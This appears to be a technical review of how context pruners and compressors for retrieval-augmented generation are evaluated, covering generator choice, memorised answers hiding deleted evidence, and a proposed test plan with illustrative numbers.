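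Refiner raised Llama-2-7B's score on all five datasets, and LongLLMLingua raised it on four. Both compressors lowered Llama-3-8B's score on all five. A study that used only Llama-2-7B would have found that both compressors usually improve accuracy.

This is awkward for the Provence footnote. With Refiner and LongLLMLingua, its "weaker" generator, Llama-2-7B, made the test easier than the stronger Llama-3-8B did.

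The compressed text also seems to have limited how accurate the generators could be. On PopQA, the three models in the table scored within 0.4 points of one another after compression, and two models with 70 billion parameters scored only slightly higher, at 59.8% and 60.8%. The scores are similar partly because Llama-3-8B lost the advantage it had with the full text, though Li and colleagues take the similarity as evidence that Refiner works well with any generator.

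The two studies' results conflict even for Refiner. It made almost no difference to the Llama 3.1 models that Hwang and colleagues tested, but Llama-3-8B lost 3 to 6 points in Li and colleagues' tests. The studies used different documents, prompts and scoring, any of which could explain the conflict.

### The same compressed text for twenty generators

Panthi and Abdelfattah looked at eight compression papers, including these two. The papers' main comparisons covered only two to four generators, and none documented whether every generator received the same compressed text. Summarizers in particular can produce different text each time. When Panthi and Abdelfattah had one model summarize the same passages three times, all three summaries were identical for only 77% of the questions.

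The researchers compressed each context once, stored the result and gave it to every generator. They used a hash, a short code computed from the text, to confirm that each generator received the same version. The questions, prompts and scoring also stayed the same. The generators ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT-4.1-mini.

In the main test, 20 generators answered 500 HotpotQA questions, once with all ten paragraphs and once with text selected by a version of RECOMP trained on HotpotQA. Average exact match rose from 33.0% to 40.4%. The generator that scored lowest with all ten paragraphs gained 23.8 points, while the one that scored highest lost 0.2. The gap between them shrank from 31.8 points to 7.8, which is 24.5% of its original size (95% interval about 0% to 38%).

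Comparing the two extremes can exaggerate such an effect, because a generator with an unusually low score was probably also unlucky and would tend to do better the next time. To check this, Panthi and Abdelfattah chose the two generators using half of the questions and measured the gap on the other half, where about 24% of the gap remained. Across the whole group, lower-scoring generators also gained more, even relative to their room for improvement.

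#### Right answers lost, wrong answers corrected

RECOMP raised average accuracy by about 7 points, but individual answers changed in both directions. It corrected 19.1% of all answers and made 35.7% of the previously correct ones wrong. Only 33.0% of answers had been correct before, so these losses amounted to about 12% of all answers.

These rates can account for most of the shrinking gap, even if strong and weak generators respond to compression in the same way. The rescued answers were 28.5% of those that had been wrong. If every generator had the same rates of rescue and damage, one with original accuracy *a* would end with

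(1 − 0.357)*a* + 0.285(1 − *a*) = 0.285 + 0.358*a*

Each additional point of original accuracy would then add only 0.36 points after compression, and a gap of 31.8 points would shrink to 11.4, not far above the observed gap of 7.8. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the actual rates were close to uniform, but a simulation with uniform rates produced fewer lasting changes in the generators' ranking than they observed.

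A strong generator therefore did worse mainly because it had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The larger Qwen2.5 model in the study by Lei and Liu lost more from deleted evidence for a similar reason. But some of the damage may be unrelated to evidence, because a generator can change its answer after almost any change to the text.

#### Other compressors and datasets

The gap shrank in every combination that Panthi and Abdelfattah tested with at least eight generators, but the amount varied widely. The table shows some of these combinations. LongMemEval is a set of questions about facts from long conversations, and SIEVE is another compressor.

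| Questions | Compressor | Generators | Average change | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | EXIT | 20 | +1.7 | 83.6% |
| HotpotQA | RECOMP | 20 | +7.4 | 24.5% |
| HotpotQA | Summary | 9 | +13.6 | 18.1% |
| Natural Questions | EXIT | 8 | −1.9 | 58.2% |
| Natural Questions | Provence | 20 | −2.3 | 40.3% |
| Natural Questions | RECOMP | 20 | −2.7 | 13.4% |
| LongMemEval | SIEVE | 15 | +5.8 | 43.2% |
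| LongMemEval | Summary | 15 | +4.2 | 4.5% |

EXIT and RECOMP ran on the same HotpotQA questions with the same generators, so the compressor must account for the difference in their results. With EXIT, the lowest-scoring generator gained only about 5 points more than the highest-scoring one. This fits the nearly equal gains that Hwang and colleagues found with their two Llama models. In their tests, EXIT kept 31% of the tokens and the extractive version of RECOMP kept 8%, so EXIT had less opportunity to remove noise or delete evidence.

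The gap shrank from 15.4 points to 0.6 on MuSiQue, but the estimate is very imprecise. The comparison was also unequal because the generators' uncompressed text had only the first eight paragraphs, while the summarizer could use all 20, so some of the improvement must have come from added evidence. When Panthi and Abdelfattah gave three generators every paragraph, only 8% to 11% of the gap in exact match still remained with the summaries.

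Changing the text doesn't always shrink the gap. On LongMemEval, Panthi and Abdelfattah replaced a keyword search with a different retriever, which changed 46% of the passages. About 92% of the gap remained, compared with 54% when SIEVE compressed the original passages. The 92% figure has a wide interval, from 54% to 113%, but the difference suggests that compression has an effect beyond simply changing the text.

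#### Low scores and weak models

A generator with a low score isn't necessarily small or poor at reading. In a MuSiQue test of three Qwen3.5 models on uncompressed text, the largest, with 397 billion parameters, scored lowest, and a model with 27 billion scored highest. On TriviaQA, the widest gap was between Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, at 53.8 points in exact match and 39.7 in token F1. Such a large gap between two capable models suggests that one often phrased its answers in ways that exact match doesn't accept.

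Compressed text could raise a generator's score simply by making its answers shorter. Shorter answers can't fully explain the results, because the gap also shrank on LongMemEval, which Panthi and Abdelfattah scored with a language model as judge. But some of the lowest scorer's 23.8-point gain on HotpotQA may reflect better formatting.

The study also leaves out models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which distractors hurt most in the tests by Amiraz and colleagues. It doesn't test why the scores changed, either. Its rates of rescue and damage can't be split into the formula's two terms, because that would require knowing which compressed contexts had lost their evidence.

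### Provence with stronger generators

Pruning with Provence lowered scores by 2.3 points on average and left 40.3% of the gap between the highest and lowest scorers, so the highest scorer did worse from pruning than the lowest. If the gap was *G* points before pruning, the highest scorer's change was 0.597*G* points worse than the lowest scorer's. With an original gap of 20 points, for example, the difference would be about 12 points, and the highest scorer might have lost 8 points while the lowest gained 4.

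Since accuracy also fell on average, the highest scorer almost certainly lost accuracy, while the lowest either lost less or gained. This is the opposite of what the Provence footnote implies, and it changes how to interpret Llama-2's original gain of 0.8 points.

The evidence is limited, though. The test had only 323 questions, so a loss of 2.3 points is about seven answers per generator. It marked an answer correct only if it matched an accepted wording, whereas Chirkova and colleagues used a language model as judge. Under token F1, a somewhat larger share of the gap remained (47.9%). The passages also came from a different retrieval run, so the two results don't show how Llama-2 would have ranked among the 20 generators.

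### Telling a good pruner from a bad one

Researchers usually want to know which of several pruners is best, and a generator that loses little accuracy overall may still be good at showing this. Suppose two pruners leave equally clean text but one keeps the evidence more often. By the formula, the difference between their scores is

difference = Δ*r* × (*a*꜀ − *m*)

where Δ*r* is the difference in the share of questions whose evidence survives. In the invented example, *a*꜀ − *m* is 50 points for the weak generator and 32 for the strong one. A pruner that kept the evidence for 80% of questions instead of 70% would score 5 points higher with the weak generator but only 3.2 points higher with the strong one.

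This argument for a weak generator is better than the one about the size of the loss, because the gain from reduced noise is the same for both pruners and cancels out. But it still requires a generator that answers accurately from clean text. If the weak generator's accuracy on clean text were only 45%, *a*꜀ − *m* would be 25 points, and the strong generator would separate the pruners better.

Score gaps between compressors have been at least as large with stronger generators as with weaker ones. In the averages reported by Hwang and colleagues, the best and worst compressors were 6.5 points apart with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.3 with the 70-billion one. Li and colleagues compared three compressors, and the range of scores was wider with Llama-3-8B than with Llama-2-7B on four of the five datasets. On HotpotQA, it was 21.0 points with Llama-3-8B and 17.8 with Llama-2-7B. These compressors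 also differed in how much noise they removed and how readable their output was, so the ranges don't measure only the effect of deleting evidence.

### Pruners that depend on the generator

So far, *r* has been the same for every generator, because each received the same pruned text. But some pruners use the generator itself to decide what to delete. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Information Gain Pruning, which keeps a passage only if it sufficiently increases the generator's certainty in its answer.

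The method first has the generator answer without any passages. For each token of the answer, it takes the *K* most likely choices, computes the entropy of their probabilities, and divides by log *K*, so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means that all *K* choices are equally likely. The average over the answer is the generator's uncertainty, *U*(*q*). The method then repeats this with each passage *d* in the prompt and computes

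information gain = *U*(*q*) − *U*(*q*, *d*)

The pruning method removes passages whose gain is below a threshold and ranks the rest. Song and colleagues report that, in one setting with several passages per question, this raised average F1 by a relative 12% to 20% over using the retriever's results directly and cut the generator's input by 76% to 79%. They also report that the method maintained or improved answer quality with generators of different families and sizes.

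Such a pruner can delete evidence when the generator has a strong memory. Suppose a passage containing the answer lowers a weak generator's uncertainty from 0.60 to 0.15, but lowers a strong generator's only from 0.10 to 0.05 because it has already memorized the answer. The information gain is 0.45 for the weak generator and 0.05 for the strong one. With a threshold of 0.10, the pruner keeps the evidence for the weak generator and deletes it for the strong one, which will probably answer correctly anyway. In this case, the pruner makes more mistakes with the strong generator, but those mistakes are less likely to lower the generator's accuracy.

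## Ways to stop memory from hiding pruning errors

A stress test for a pruner should lower the pruner's score when it deletes evidence. In the formula for comparing two pruners, the size of the drop depends on *a*꜀ − *m*, where *a*꜀ is the generator's accuracy on clean text that contains the evidence and *m* is its accuracy once the evidence is gone. An ideal generator would answer every question correctly with the evidence and none without it.

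The test also shouldn't add new failures. If the generator misreads intact text or refuses to answer, its errors look like errors caused by pruning. The result is useful only if it also holds for the generator people will actually use.

### How well a weak generator does the job

A weak generator costs little to run and usually has a low *m* because it has memorized less, but its *a*꜀ is often low too. Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model rarely found the answer in its passages, so deleting the evidence for a tenth of the questions it couldn't answer from memory would lower its score on that whole set by only about 1.5 points. In 24% of its failures, the model refused or hedged even though the answer was in the passage.

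A weak generator can also shrink the measured differences between pruners. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, had several models read paragraphs and judge whether candidate answers were correct. Always answering "no" would score 55.6%. Even with the full text, two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did not score detectably higher than that, so their scores could not be used to judge a pruner. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 75.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna scored 88.2%. When these two models read the same shortened paragraphs, LLMLingua2 beat random deletion by 5.9 points with the smaller model and by 12.1 with gpt-6-luna.

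Context pruning may help a weak generator but hurt a stronger one, or the reverse. Refiner, for example, had opposite effects on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

### Removing questions the generator can already answer

The most direct way to lower *m* is to ask the generator every question without context and discard the ones it gets right. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory for AI agents, describes such a filter. Three models attempted 1,604 questions without the source text, and the filter removed the 190 (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. The prompt told the models to abstain unless they were confident, so the filter could miss questions that a model partly remembered. It could also miss questions that only one model answered correctly.

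On some common datasets, filtering removes far more. In *When Context Misleads*, Qwen2.5-14B answered 65.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly without context, so only about a third would remain for that model. Those would mostly be about less famous subjects. A larger share of them would probably also have faulty reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

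*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a strong model with a weak one to filter faulty questions out of the training data for a model with search tools. It kept a question only if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 points above the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeded. When the weak model does better, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong. This filter is a good use for a weak model, but it would bias any comparison between weak and strong generators because it selects questions that favor the strong one.

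Filtering also can't guarantee that the generator will fail when given the pruned text. The sentences left after pruning may help it remember or guess the answer, as insufficient documents did for Gemini 1.5 Pro on FreshQA. Retesting the same models without context on the questions that passed the filter isn't a reliable check. *RECON* reports such a score but calls it biased downward, because the filter had selected questions that these models mostly failed.

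### Private, recent and invented material

Another approach is to use material the generator can't have memorized. Private documents are suitable, although the larger losses on syllabi in Chirkova and colleagues' tests may have had other causes. Recent news works only until newer models train on it. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRGB Benchmark* that obscure facts have the same weakness.

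Invented facts can bring *m* close to zero while leaving *a*꜀ high. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) reports tests of five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on synthetic documents. The models' F1 scores were between 0 and 2.2 out of 100 without evidence, and between 90.3 and 100 with only the necessary evidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0 without the evidence and 100 with it, so even a fairly small generator can come close to the ideal if the text is easy enough.

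But results on invented text may not carry over to real text. In the synthetic test, all five models did better with a few retrieved chunks than with the full text. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 97.5 with the chunks and 53.8 with the full text. On HotpotQA, every model did better with the full text, probably because the retriever often missed part of the evidence the questions require. Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.0 with the chunks and 73.3 with the full text.

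Models can also guess answers about unfamiliar material. Yao and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna multiple-choice questions about long conversations, and it answered 81.4% correctly without seeing the conversations. The wrong options were answers to other questions about the same conversation, so many of them probably didn't fit the question. With the whole conversation, the model scored 96.8%, which left only about 15 points to show differences between pruners. With harder wrong options, the score without the conversation fell to 60.2%.

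### Replacing facts with placeholders

Tan and colleagues kept real subjects but changed the facts about them. Their Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark starts from 16,033 facts, each stored as a subject, an attribute and a value. Language models wrote documents about the subjects, with a placeholder where the value belonged. The testing software fills each placeholder with a value of the right type, such as a date, and changes the correct answer to match, so a generator that answers from its memory of the real world will usually be wrong. The software repeats each question with three different values and averages the scores.

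In one example, a document dates a performance of Mozart's "Turkish March" to November 9, 1786. A distractor dates a performance by Bobby McFerrin, a singer born in 1950, to October 7, 1783. GPT-4o answered with McFerrin's date.

The benchmark has 3,887 questions in English and 3,387 in Chinese. Tan and colleagues checked them by running several strong models without distractors, then manually reviewing the roughly 30% that multiple models missed. The table shows accuracy in English with up to nine distractors per question. Some questions only require finding a stated fact, while others require combining facts or reasoning from them.

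| Model | Finding | Combining | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2% | 82.1% | 76.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 88.4% | 76.3% | 68.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.0% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 83.2% | 58.9% | 61.5% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.9% | 56.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |

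With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better than GPT-4o and a much larger Qwen2.5 model. A small model that reasons before answering may therefore suit a stress test, because it can use the context well and probably remembers less than a large one. GPT-4o scored lower partly because of its answer format, as the GPT-4 models often gave only the month and year when the text also gave the day.

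For about 30% of the questions, Qwen2.5 models of every size answered correctly with some values and incorrectly with others. A test with only one value per question would have hidden this inconsistency.

Tan and colleagues didn't test any pruners, but their method would reveal many deletions that memory would otherwise hide. One drawback is that changing a fact about a familiar subject creates a knowledge conflict, and a generator may answer from memory even when the evidence is intact. Without a run on the unpruned text, that error would look like a pruning error. The pruner may also delete different text when a value changes, so researchers would need to run it separately on each version.

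### Scoring the same questions under four conditions

Researchers can measure how well the generator does without the evidence and take that into account, rather than trying to eliminate memory. *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* (2024) used closed-book runs as a lower bound and runs with the correct source text as an upper bound when comparing 45 RAG systems.

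Xia's protocol builds on this idea. Each model answers every question without evidence, with the full context, with retrieved chunks, and with only the annotated evidence. The answer format, generation settings and scoring stay the same. If *S* is the score in each condition, then a context *c* recovers this share of the benefit of the evidence:

recovered share = (*S*(*c*) − *S*(none)) / (*S*(evidence only) − *S*(none))

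For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, the full context recovered about 94% of the benefit [(73.3 − 24.1) / (76.7 − 24.1)], and the retrieved chunks recovered about 66%. Xia's figures differ slightly because they are averages over groups of similar questions. The table shows F1 scores for 200 HotpotQA questions, with Xia's recovered shares in the last two columns.

| Model | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved chunks | Evidence only | Recovered, full | Recovered, retrieved |
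|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.1 | 73.3 | 59.0 | 76.7 | 91% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.1 | 68.9 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 79% | 56% |
| Gemma3-12B | 29.1 | 66.8 | 56.1 | 79.1 | 72% | 54% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.2 | 64.9 | 55.2 | 76.1 | 74% | 57% |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 35.2 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 83.0 | 81% | 54% |

The recovered share is meaningless when evidence doesn't improve the score, so Xia left out those groups. For the Qwen and Gemma models, this excluded 9 or 10 of the 38 groups, all made up of questions that compare two things. Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.8 on its excluded groups both with no evidence and with only the evidence. A pruner could delete all the evidence for such questions without lowering the score.

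To test a pruner, researchers could add the pruned text as another condition, but the recovered share would still combine the loss from deleted evidence with the gain from less noise. In synthetic documents of 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B recovered only 16% of the benefit when given the full text, but 100% when given short retrieved excerpts. A pruner that left equally short text but kept the evidence for only half the questions could therefore appear very successful, raising the recovered share from 16% to about 50%, despite deleting the evidence for the other half.

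The score without evidence also depends on the prompt. An instruction to answer only from the context has to change when there is no context, as in Fasolino's test.

### Comparing a pruner with random deletion

Yao and colleagues compared each pruner with random deletion at the same length, so that any difference couldn't be due to shorter text alone. They used 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a dataset with several questions per paragraph. If a pruner used the question, they gave it one question per paragraph and hid the others until it had finished. The hidden questions matter for AI agents, which may reuse shortened text in later steps. A pruner like Provence can process the original text again for each new question, so it doesn't need to keep evidence for the others.

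The study's main pruner prompted gpt-6-luna to judge whether each sentence was necessary for the known question, then kept the sentences most likely to be necessary. The table shows gpt-6-luna's accuracy with a quarter of the tokens left. With the full text, the model scored about 89% on both kinds of question.

| Method | Known question | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences chosen by gpt-6-luna | 78.7% | 67.9% |
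| LongLLMLingua | 74.6% | 67.6% |
| LLMLingua2 | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Random sentences | 67.3% | 68.3% |

Text cut by three quarters gave a score of 67.9% on hidden questions, and deleting sentences at random did just as well. When the question was known, choosing sentences with gpt-6-luna recovered about half of the accuracy that random deletion lost.

A paragraph about Pushkin shows how a pruner can delete text needed to answer a hidden question. The known question was whether he was a published and recognized author, so the pruner kept the two sentences about his early success. It deleted the sentence about his transfer from the capital, which was the subject of a hidden question. Random deletion happened to keep that sentence.

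The contrast between the known and hidden questions was even larger with summaries. When another model, qwen3.8-flash, summarized each paragraph for the known question, accuracy on that question was 88.5%, almost as high as with the full text, but accuracy on the hidden questions was 2.9 points lower than with random deletion.

LLMLingua2 did best on the hidden questions, although it had done badly with Llama-2 in the Provence test. It kept about the same share of the evidence's words as random deletion, but because it mostly dropped words like "the" and "of", it kept 48% of the more informative words, compared with 26% for random deletion. Evidently gpt-6-luna can work with broken sentences, at least when it only has to judge candidate answers. This fits the suspicion that Llama-2's trouble with broken text made token pruners look worse in the Provence test.

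LLMLingua2 no longer had a detectable advantage on material that no model could remember. This material was records of AI agents handling retail orders, with questions about exact identifiers such as order numbers. Choosing whole messages and tool outputs with gpt-6-luna beat random deletion by 22.3 points on hidden questions.

#### Right answers without support

On FEVER, a set of true and false claims to check against Wikipedia text, LLMLingua2 beat random deletion by 21.0 points on hidden claims. But even when at most a fifth of the evidence's informative words survived, gpt-6-luna still labeled 56.0% of true claims as supported after LLMLingua2 and 26.8% after random deletion. It may have remembered these facts or inferred them from the remaining fragments.

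Yao and colleagues therefore also scored answers by what the remaining text supported, so the correct answer became "not enough info" once all the evidence was gone. Choosing sentences with gpt-6-luna beat random deletion by 25.2 points under the ordinary scoring. Under the new scoring of the same answers, the difference was −1.0 points (interval −3.9 to +2.2).

The chosen sentences still contained more of the evidence, with about 59% of its words compared with 26% for random deletion. The new scoring gives the generator credit for recognizing that evidence is missing, so even a pruner that deleted everything could score well. The scoring measures whether the generator's answers fit the text, but judging the pruner also requires measuring how much evidence it kept.

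A more direct test compared two shortened texts for each hidden claim, one with all the evidence and one with none, both with the same number of sentences. Accuracy on FEVER was 95% with the evidence and 45% without it. For true claims, accuracy fell from 94% to 21%, but for false claims it was 97% with the evidence and 98% without. The model rejected claims when it found no support for them, so testing it on false claims could not reveal missing evidence.

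### A test plan for one pruner

Before using Provence with a large commercial model, a team should test it with that model and with a small model that uses provided context well but can answer few of the test questions from memory. A reasonable requirement for the small model is at least 80% accuracy when given only the evidence and less than 10% when given no context.

The team needs about 1,500 questions with marked evidence, preferably about its own documents. It should avoid yes-or-no questions and others that are easy to guess. Each generator answers every question with the following:

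- no context
- the full retrieved text
- only the evidence
- the pruned text
- text of the same length as the pruned text, made by deleting random sentences, with several random versions per question

For questions whose evidence the pruner deleted, there are two more conditions:

- the pruned text with the deleted evidence put back
- the pruned text with an equal length of other deleted text put back

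The last two conditions separate the effect of evidence from that of length, much like Lei and Liu's matched deletions. Lei and Liu's SELD score could also flag suspicious cases where nobody has marked the evidence. Yao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on answers that had become wrong after pruning. Putting back all the deleted evidence for a question corrected 86% of these answers, compared with 21% when they added other sentences.

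The team should store every shortened text so that both generators receive exactly the same versions, and use the instruction it plans to use in practice. Here are some invented results, in numbers of correct answers:

| | Commercial model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| **All 1,500 questions** | | |
| Full text | 1,200 | 900 |
| Pruned text | 1,200 | 960 |
| **150 questions with deleted evidence** | | |
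| Pruned text | 60 | 24 |
| Evidence put back | 120 | 105 |
| Other text put back | 66 | 30 |
| **Answers lost with the evidence** | 54 | 75 |

The commercial model lost 54 answers, or 3.6 points, because pruning deleted evidence, and the small model lost 75 answers, or 5.0 points. Removing noise hid both losses, so if the team compared only the full and pruned text, it would conclude that pruning was harmless for the commercial model and helpful for the small one.

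McNemar's test, which Pandey also used, can check whether such a difference is due to chance. It uses only the questions a model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. If the commercial model got 60 questions right only with the evidence and 6 right only with the other text, the 95% interval for its loss would be about 2.6 to 4.6 points. The comparison between full and pruned text is less precise, with an interval of about ±2 points if pruning changed the verdict on 15% of answers.

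The commercial model still answered 60 of the 150 questions correctly when given the pruned text. To find out why, the team can replace the answer with a different value everywhere in the original documents, delete the same sentences as before, and ask again. If the model gives the new value, the remaining text probably still contains it, so the deleted sentences weren't the only evidence. If it gives the old value, it is answering from memory, and the pruner's mistake could matter once that fact changes.

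If restoring the deleted evidence improves answers clearly more than restoring other text, pruning removed evidence that the model needed. If this happens only with the small model, the commercial model can probably make up for the missing evidence on these questions, but it may not be able to on less familiar ones. If it happens with neither model, and both answer well from the evidence alone, the deleted evidence was probably redundant. If the models answer no better from the pruned text than from randomly shortened text of the same length, the test hasn't shown that the pruner is good at choosing what to keep, even if accuracy is close to that with the full text.
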